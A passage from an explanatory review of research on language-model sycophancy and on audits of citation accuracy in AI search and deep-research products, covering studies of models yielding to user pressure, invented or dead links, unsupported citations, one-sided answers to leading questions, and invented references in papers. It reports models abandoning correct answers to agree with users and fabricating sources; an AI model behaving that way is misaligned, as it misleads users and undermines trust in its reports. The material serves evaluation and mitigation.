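Yang and colleagues tested three model families after each training stage and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference alignment, which is a reason to start with the SFT data. Pressure-Tune shows that well-chosen SFT examples can greatly reduce sycophancy under a form of pressure that the model was trained to resist.

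The agents' results seem to favour changing the training method instead. When Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary SFT, the best sycophancy score was 4.5% if they could create their own data and 6.0% with public data. The best score rose to 18.7% when the agents could train a model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model, and unlike Pressure-Tune, the agents could not use a stronger model to write explanations.

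Better data helped a larger model more. In another experiment, an agent could change only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version reached 65% on a combined measure of ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the combined score doesn't show how much sycophancy improved.

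Cleaning up SFT data would not remove sources of sycophancy introduced later in training. The GPT-4o update shows that adding a seemingly useful reward can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that seemingly neutral preference pairs can also pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the responses. The paper recommends taking the preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and factual multiple-choice questions.

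Developers have good reason to improve supervised fine-tuning data, but they also need to control later rewards and measure sycophancy again after each training stage. According to Shapira and colleagues' theorem, a lower starting rate of sycophancy limits the effect of rewarding agreement, but strong enough training can still overcome this limit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

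## Experiments that set evidence against user pressure

Developers can help a model resist a mistaken user without retraining it, by giving it evidence or a way to check what the user says. Evidence in the prompt protects some models but not others, and it can make a model more likely to give in. Checking has worked better, because models seldom give in on a claim they can easily refute themselves. But many claims are hard or impossible for them to refute.

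### Climate reports against a user who disagrees

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) took 770 claims from two U.S. National Climate Assessments, which give each finding a confidence rating of very high, high, medium or low. They asked nineteen models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters to name the rating for each claim.

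At the first level of evidence, the model saw only the claim. The second level added a summary of the studies and data behind it, the third added uncertainties and research gaps, and the fourth added the authors' explanation of their confidence. The question was either neutral or came with one of three kinds of pressure: the user called the evidence weak, asked whether the model was overestimating, or said that several researchers disagreed. Under all three kinds of pressure, the user pushed for a rating far from the correct one, such as "low" for a finding rated "high".

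Given only the claim, Mistral 7B chose the right rating 52.9% of the time when the question was neutral and 4.3% of the time under the appeal to authority. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 7.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 31.8% to 28.3%. The sceptical question reduced Llama's accuracy more, to 14.7%. The table shows accuracy under the appeal to authority as the researchers added evidence.

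| Model | Claim only | + evidence summary | + research gaps | + explanation of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

The evidence summary helped Mistral and Qwen a lot, but Llama and Gemma did worse with it than without it, and worse still when they also saw the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that presenting uncertainties without the authors' overall judgment allows a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

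Gemma's mistakes also became more serious. The researchers measured this with the ranked probability score, which penalises a rating more the further it is from the right one. If the right rating is "very high", a model that gives "high" a probability of 100% scores 1, and a model that gives "low" a probability of 100% scores 3. Gemma's score rose with the evidence summary and again with the research gaps.

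All four models recovered to their best scores at the last level, but the authors' explanation provided there often gives the answer away because it uses the same standard terms as the rating. A model that always answered "high" would score 53.9%, because 415 of the 770 claims have that rating. Mistral beat this by less than 5 points, and Qwen2.5 32B, a much larger model, reached only 66.5%.

The same baseline may explain why the tiny Gemma 3 270M scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to authority: it may have answered "high" almost every time. Gemma 3 1B and 4B scored 0% under the same pressure, which is what a model would score if it agreed with the user on every claim. A model's score can therefore stay the same under pressure because its answers depend on neither the evidence nor the user.

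Each pressure prompt also ended with an instruction to rate the claim "accordingly", so part of the drop could come from obeying that instruction rather than deferring to an opinion. The experiment measures prompt deference, not capitulation. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities of four letters, so the models could not work through the evidence in writing.

### How hard a claim is to check

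Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplied no documents in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They asked how hard it would be for the model to refute the user unaided. Their measure, verification cost, is the fewest clues needed to refute the user, as a small puzzle can show. Suppose a Dane, a Swede and a Briton live in a row of three houses, and each owns one pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. There are three clues:

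1. The Swede owns the fish.
2. The Briton lives in the middle house.
3. The dog lives in the middle house.

The Dane must therefore own the cat. If the user insists that the Dane owns the fish, clue 1 alone refutes this. If the user insists on the dog, refuting the claim takes both clues 2 and 3, which together show that the Briton owns the dog. The number of clues needed therefore depends on the user's claim, although the question is the same.

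The researchers built 12 pairs of such puzzle questions. Both questions in a pair used the same clues, but refuting the user's answer required one clue for the "shallow" question and 4, 8, 12 or 16 for the "deep" one. The full set of 200 items also included facts, equations and questions without a checkable answer. Eight current models from eight developers answered them with extended reasoning off. After the first answer, the user pushed the same wrong answer, or the same opinion, three times. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorsed what the user had pushed, excluding those where it had agreed from the start.

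| Kind of question | Example | What could refute the user | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established facts | The boiling point of water | One recalled fact | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzles | The colour of the Swede's house | One clue | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzles | The Dane's pet | 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | The exact number of stars in a certain galaxy | No established value | 8.0% |
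| Contested policy | Abortion law | No agreed answer | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath or a slow walk this evening | No right answer | 77.0% |

When refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues, models ended up agreeing with the user 48.0% of the time. Puzzle size accounts for some of that increase, since puzzles where refutation took 4 clues had three houses and those where it took 16 had seven. But size can't explain the difference within pairs of questions that share one set of clues, where every model gave in more often on the deep question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points.

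Deep questions are usually harder to solve as well as harder to check, and systems of equations help to separate the two. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a long calculation, but checking a proposed solution may take only one substitution. One of the smaller systems contained the equation

5x + y + 3z + 5w = −5,

and the user proposed x = 2, y = −7, z = 4 and w = −3. These values make the left side 10 − 7 + 12 − 15 = 0, so the proposal is wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems with reasoning off, yet only 1.2% of its conversations ended with the user's solution. A cheap check can apparently protect a model that cannot find the answer.

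That figure counts only the last reply. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's solution at some point in 27.6% of the conversations about equations. In those about deep puzzles, it endorsed the user's answer at some point in 59.8% but at the end in only 12.5%. When the eight models withdrew a concession on a question with a known answer, they returned to the correct answer only 23% of the time.

The 77.0% for personal choices is not an error rate, because a model that recommends the bath has made no mistake. Questions about unknowable quantities are more relevant to hallucination. In these, the user supplies an invented figure, and the right reply is that nobody has established one. Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the figure, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted it 35.6% of the time. Training a model to admit what it doesn't know might therefore also make it less likely to accept a user's invented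 facts, although this experiment did not compare training methods.

### Giving in for lack of an answer

Most concessions on deep puzzles came when the model usually couldn't solve the puzzle without pressure. Models conceded in 35.5% of these conversations (114 of 321), compared with 3.5% (11 of 310) when they could reliably solve the puzzle.

Whether a model's first answer was right made little difference by itself to how often it gave in. In 70 conversations, a model gave the right answer, presumably by luck, to a puzzle it usually got wrong. It then gave in 38.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% when its first answer was wrong. A benchmark that counts every abandoned right answer as sycophancy would include these cases, even though the model had no sound basis for defending its answer.

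Yao and colleagues found firm answers much less resistant to user pressure than Yang and colleagues did, but they tested smaller models that replied with a single letter. Yang and colleagues used newer models that could write out their replies, and these models often quoted the clue that contradicted the user or substituted the user's values into an equation.

Yang and colleagues then let two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reason as long as their settings allowed. Claude's success rate on deep puzzles before any pushback rose from 69.9% to 100%, and GPT's rose from 24.4% to 98.1%. The share of deep-puzzle conversations that ended in agreement with the user fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT. Across all 1,196 puzzle and equation conversations at this setting, neither model ended with the user's answer.

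Those percentages probably overstate Claude's improvement. Claude ran out of space on some items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, and the researchers excluded those replies. In conversations that finished under both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points. Reasoning also had little effect on GPT's endorsement of personal choices (91.0% to 89.6%), while Claude's fell from 44.2% to 25.2%.

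Unlike a puzzle, a question about a date or a law may not contain all the information needed to answer it. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* tested reasoning in Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek on questions derived from online searches. When the models had first been uncertain, reasoning made Qwen and Doubao more likely to adopt the user's false belief, at rates of 56.1% and 39.8%. When the models had first answered correctly, reasoning made DeepSeek and Doubao less likely to switch to the user's answer, but made Qwen more likely to. An uncertain model may use the extra reasoning to find reasons the user could be right.

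### When the user brings the citation

In the experiments described so far, the user offered only opinions and claims of authority. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with four user rebuttals, the strongest of which included a made-up citation.

Fanous and colleagues found that models most often dropped right answers when a rebuttal included a citation, and most often corrected wrong ones after a simple contradiction. References, which developers add to chatbots to guard against invented facts, can therefore act as pressure when they come from the user. The study also found that sycophantic behaviour persisted 78.5% of the time.

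The experiment can't show how much the citation itself contributed. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, points out that each rebuttal repeats the previous ones, so the version with a citation also contains the contradiction, the claim of expertise and the argument. The same critique applies to SycEval's headline sycophancy rate of 58.19%, which counts justified corrections together with harmful ones.

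Citations can also make models reject true statements. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached real and fabricated references to true and false claims and tested seven models. Adding a fabricated reference to a true claim made every model more likely to deny the claim, by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. The prestige of the supposed journal or venue made no difference.

Citations made the Llama, Claude and GPT models less likely to accept false claims, but made the Gemma models and Phi-4 more likely to accept them. The Llama, Claude and GPT models may have become more suspicious of any claim with a reference, which would explain why they rejected both true and false claims more often. Suspicion can't explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4, which did worse on both kinds of claim.

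If a user cites a source that doesn't exist, a reference checker could catch this by searching a catalogue before the model responds to the argument. It can't do this when the user only gives an opinion, and a real source can still be wrong.

### Objections with and without another answer

A user can say that an answer is wrong, propose a different one, or do both. Most experiments combine the two. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated them by keeping the question and first answer the same and changing only the user's reply. Qwen2.5 7B had answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

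| The user's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the proposed answer changes the model's reply and the objection does not. This is true of corrections, which were rare unless the user named the right answer. It is less true of damage. An objection with no alternative cost the model 71 right answers, almost as many as a wrong suggestion did. (Most of the right answers apparently lost when the user stated the correct one are scoring errors, because the first answer was a different form of the same name.)

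The model also did little to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Suggesting the right answer corrected 70% of its mistakes, while suggesting a wrong answer turned 65% of its correct replies into incorrect ones.

A gentler objection changes fewer answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while an explicit false counter-claim changed 15 to 34%. Tran's version told the model that it was wrong, which is a claim rather than a question. Once the user has named an answer, the surrounding words may matter little. Yang and colleagues found that simply repeating the user's answer led to agreement 15.0% of the time, and that adding fallacies or emotional appeals led to it slightly less often.

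Tran also tested whether a retrieved sentence could correct errors that had survived a request to answer again. Across four models, the best-matching sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67 to 76% of these errors, while the best-matching sentence without the answer corrected 2 to 12%. The top search result corrected only 22 to 27%, because it often lacked the answer.

Irrelevant evidence also reduced accuracy. On questions the models had answered correctly, adding a sentence that didn't contain the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. Whether retrieval corrects errors or introduces them can therefore depend on whether it finds the right passage. The test shows how retrieval affects hallucination, but nobody disputed the evidence, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep a corrected answer if a user objected.

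Giving Qwen2.5 7B the option to abstain was a poor substitute for evidence. It abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it had right.

### Believing a source and believing a user

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that models use evidence and give in to users through the same process. The study gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that they could answer, then attributed a wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Models followed the user more often than they followed an anonymous acquaintance, but less often than they followed credible sources. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the professor.

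This is encouraging for evidence as a defence, because a good source can outweigh the user. But the models were responding to a description of the source, which a user can write without having looked anything up. When the user said that a tool had returned an answer, most models followed that answer nearly as often as when the tool returned it directly.

The study also tested whether the models agreed with users to win their approval. It told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against a deliberate effort to win approval in the moment. Approval could still be the origin of the habit, because a model trained to agree could keep agreeing even when the user won't see its answer.

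The model that resisted users more also resisted credible sources more, even when their suggestions were correct. On questions that the models had first answered wrongly, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's correct suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from credible sources, Opus adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

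To find out whether sycophancy and deference to reliable sources share a mechanism, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to zero. They chose the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Both models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. When the researchers chose weights again using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two mechanisms therefore seem to partly overlap.

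Presenting the argument differently may avoid part of this trade-off. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they saw both positions side by side. A developer could give a separate model the original answer, the objection, and the evidence, without saying who held each position. That model could still accept a valid correction.

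### Why the results differ

Claude Sonnet 5 appears in two of these experiments. It ended up endorsing the user's wrong answer on only 0.5% of established facts in the test by Yang and colleagues, but adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the study of sources. The second figure includes correct suggestions. That study also used harder questions and wrong options that another model found plausible, and Sonnet could reply only with a letter. Even a strong model's measured resistance to user pressure can therefore depend on what it has to check and how much room it has to check it.

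The difficulty of verification may also explain the climate results. An evidence summary of about 2,200 characters doesn't directly state whether experts would call their confidence "high" or "medium", so the model must weigh the evidence itself. The explanation of confidence often names the rating, so the model can simply compare. All four models in the table improved most or recovered when given this explanation. The size and age of the models probably contributed too, but Koneru and colleagues found no steady improvement with size, and they did not test frontier models.

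A model that can look things up can gather evidence and check a user's claim against it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, on actions that were appropriate only if no other record depended on the one in question. The user sometimes claimed that none did, and a search could prove this false. Among 27 older agents that acted reliably when the claim was true, mistaken action fell from about two thirds of cases without the false claim to under a third with it. They seem to have learned from the claim what to check. The newest models usually opened the records behind the search result and never acted on a false claim.

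Such a check depends on the tool being reliable. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results agents received from web searches, code and other models, and found that agents often adopted the errors even when they could answer correctly without a tool. Some questioned a result in their reasoning but passed it to the user without a warning. Prompting agents to verify results reduced this and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right. The user's mistake can also shape the search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes chatbots that accept a false premise and then gather material consistent with it.

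## Audits of released products and counts of published errors

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity can search the web and answer with links. Many also offer a "deep research" agent, which searches for several minutes and writes a long report. Outside testers can't change how these products work, so they ask questions and check the answers. Their audits measure how often a whole product fails but usually can't isolate the cause.

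*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that generative search engines often fail to cite accurately and sometimes credit claims to irrelevant or nonexistent sources. Later audits examine these problems separately.

### Dead links and invented links

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. Their program requested every web address that a product cited and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy from any date. A copy meant that the page had once existed, while no copy suggested that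 the model had invented the address.

They ran this test on answers that ten products had given to 100 research tasks. The table shows six of the ten.

| Product | Addresses | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
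| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

None of the dead addresses from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or their "mini" versions had an archived copy. This would make sense if the models generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results, but Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the products to confirm it.

The figures for invented addresses could be too high or too low, although Rao and colleagues call them a lower bound. The archive is incomplete, so the test would count a real address as invented if its page disappeared before the archive copied it.

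The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models, so longer research doesn't necessarily produce more invented addresses.

A second test put expert-written questions to three newer models and collected 168,021 links. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3 (9.4% dead) and GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 (8.5% dead). Reddit, which limits automated checks, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links. Rao and colleagues tried some of these by hand and counted them all as working. If none worked, GPT-5.1's share of dead links would rise from 8.5% to 26.7%.

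The researchers also built a correction tool, urlhealth, that a model can call while it writes. It reports whether an address works, used to work or has probably never existed, and the model can then replace the link. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% being dead. GPT-5.1 also gave only 11.1 links per question in this experiment, so it may have improved partly by citing less.

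The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of the final links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block programs. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to pages that were live or merely blocked. A model also has to act on the tool's reports. The small GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

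### Whether the page supports the sentence

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in reports on 100 research tasks, which experts in 22 fields wrote, half in English and half in Chinese. A judging model extracted each statement with its link, removed repeats, read the page and decided whether it supported the statement. The share of statements judged to be supported was 90.2% for Perplexity Deep Research, 83.6% for Grok Deeper Search, 81.4% for Gemini and 78.0% for OpenAI. Gemini's reports still contained the most supported citations, averaging 111 each, compared with 31 for Perplexity.

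This measure is citation precision, so statements without a link don't count. Some open-source agents hardly cite anything. In *DREAM* (2026), Smolagents Open Deep Research beat two other open-source agents on factuality and writing quality but scored 4.78 for citation integrity because it rarely tied claims to sources. Another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, scored 1.03.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured both problems. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public products and recorded which sources each statement in an answer cited and which of the listed sources supported it. Comparing these records gives citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their statement, and the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the statement has a link. The table also includes one-sidedness, which they calculated only for debate questions.

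| Product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Perplexity had few citations, and more than half of them were accurate, but its listed sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two thirds of them uncited, so a long source list can make an answer look more carefully checked than it is.

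Several of these numbers should be treated with caution. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text but 50.3% in its table. For GPT-5 deep research, three different measures are all exactly 87.5%, and the share of unsupported statements is exactly the remaining 12.5%. The judging model also classed most statements from Gemini and Perplexity as irrelevant to the question, which left roughly three statements per Gemini answer and seven per Perplexity answer to check for support. Its decisions about support correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.

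*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, checks whether reports cite the right primary documents. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks based on real user requests, and about five of the criteria for each task concern these citations. For instance, a report on a company's finances might have to cite the company's official filing, and citing an accurate news article instead would earn no credit on that criterion. Perplexity's own agent scored highest on citations, at 64.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 with search scored 56.2%, Gemini Deep Research 51.5% and OpenAI's o3 agent 45.8%.

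Perplexity made the test and came first in it. However, experts had to revise a task or its criteria whenever Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which worked against the company. The leading system's overall score varied widely with the judging model, from 50.4% with GPT-5.2 to 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order under all three judges, but below them OpenAI's o3 agent and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places.

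Developers have since published higher scores. Steel.dev, which tracks published benchmark results, lists 86.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran that test with its own Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with the same judge and 58.8% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge. These are overall scores, so they don't show how much citations have improved.

### Answers to leading questions

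Of all these audits, *DeepTRACE* comes closest to testing for sycophancy. Its 168 debate questions come from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of controversies, and their wording favours one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for that position and one against it. Every research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions.

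The measure doesn't distinguish agreement with the user from disagreement. An answer that only explains why alternative energy can replace fossil fuels also counts as one-sided, though it contradicts the user. To detect undue agreement, testers would have to ask each question in both directions and see whether the answer reversed. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give examples in which GPT-5 deep research reversed its answer to take the user's side each time, but they don't report how often this happened.

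GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations and the fewest unsupported statements, but it still covered only one side of most debates. An agent that searches only for obstacles to replacing fossil fuels can accurately cite real pages about them. A checker that compares each sentence with its source would find no error, because it doesn't look for what the agent left out.

The research modes' answers sounded less certain than those from ordinary search. At most 19.6% of their answers to debate questions were both one-sided and very confident. In ordinary search, more than 90% of Perplexity's answers were very confident, and over 83% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

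### Tracing an error to one agent

A research product often divides its work among several models, so a correct fact can lose its citation as it passes from one model to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report.

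They compared what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. Suppose the researcher's notes include "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932", with a link to the museum. The orchestrator could make four kinds of mistake:

- It writes 1934, which nothing in the notes supports. Hirsch and colleagues call this hallucination.
- It takes the bridge's cost from a note that had no citation.
- It writes the correct date but drops the link.
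- It combines the date with the engineer's name from another source and cites only the museum.

Because the comparison covers only what the agent received, a true statement that the model recalled from training would count as a hallucination too.

The next table shows the share of sentences sampled from 20 research tasks that contained a mistake. "Searcher" refers to the summaries that this agent wrote, not the passages it copied.

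| System | Searcher | Researcher | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 62.0% | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together, which may explain why it did much worse than the other two systems. TrajectoryKit used the same small model for every role, while the other two used a stronger one for the orchestrator.

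In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final report, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. Some of the researcher's mistakes never reach the reader because the report doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. So most of the faulty sentences it introduced had a basis in the notes, but the reader couldn't trace it.

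Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the sources. Citation recall rose by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, and the reports did not get worse. Most errors remained, but the changes required no new training. The automatic diagnosis was imperfect, matching human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also classified.

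### Answers about the news

The largest audit with human judges concerns news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

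They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant problems were most often with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and attributions that nobody could verify.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
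|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini considerably raised the overall share of answers with significant problems, which was about 34% for the other three assistants. A tester once asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact, and its link led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

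The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. This may have led assistants to credit the broadcaster even when they couldn't find suitable material. The broadcasters were also judging how competitors for their audience had used their work.

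The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which included local ones. That is about 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. This is a measured case of the problem Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a model answers whether or not it has good information.

For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. Better models may have caused the improvement, but the second study also used updated methods and free versions of the assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026. That figure describes products from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

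### Questions about law and medicine

A bad citation can do more harm in law and medicine, where audits of general products give mixed results. On Rao and colleagues' expert questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% of its links on mathematics. The medical rates were lower for GPT-5.1 (7.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.3%). A dead link prevents a doctor or patient from checking the medical claim, though the claim may still be true.

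*DRACO* also includes legal and medical tasks. Perplexity's best version scored 90.2% on law and 80.5% on medicine, while OpenAI's o4-mini agent scored 62.3% and 44.2%. The benchmark penalises some mistakes far more than others. A dangerous medical recommendation can lose a system 500 points, while the largest reward for a correct item is 20. But only about three criteria per task in these two fields concern citations, so a system could score well on law overall and still cite the wrong case.

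### Why the rates differ

Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90.2% in *DeepResearch Bench* and 58.0% in *DeepTRACE*. Both studies measured whether the linked page supports the statement, but they tested the product at different times and used different judging models. *DeepResearch Bench* used research tasks written by experts, while more than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* were leading questions about public debates. *DeepTRACE* also left out pages that its program couldn't read, about 15% of the total. Because of these differences, the two percentages can't show whether the product got worse.

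An audit's results can depend even more on what it counts. Suppose a report about the bridge makes ten claims and gives links for five of them. Four of the linked pages support their claims, and the fifth link is dead. The report's citation accuracy is 80%, but only 40% of its claims have a supporting citation, and 20% of its links are dead.

Counting whole answers gives higher error rates than counting claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of a serious error, about 40% of ten-claim answers contain at least one serious error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So the 45% of news answers with a significant problem can't be compared with the share of sentences or links that fail in another audit.

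A claim can also fail for different reasons. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) separate claims that are absent from the cited page from claims that nobody can verify externally. An audit that counts both as errors will report a higher error rate for the same reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* also compares three judging models with financial experts who graded the quality of investment reports. When comparing two reports, GPT-5 matched the experts 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. The quality of a report is more subjective than whether a source supports a claim, but a judge's errors can clearly change the result of an audit.

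### Invented references in published papers

Audits measure what products write, but an author can delete an invented reference before submitting a paper. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references remained. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

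A program first looked for each reference's title in two large indexes of academic work and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the program had misread. That left 1.54% without a match. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it found the work or found several papers citing the same title.

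Some real references will fail such a search, so the researchers didn't label each unmatched one as invented. Instead, they used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as a baseline for ordinary errors. If 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before then and 14 have none now, they would estimate that language models invented 4 of the 14, though nobody can tell which 4.

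By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central were invented. This came to about 12,700 invented references a month. Nearly two thirds were in PubMed Central, where the estimate rests on a 10% sample of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, which is partly a projection because it assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

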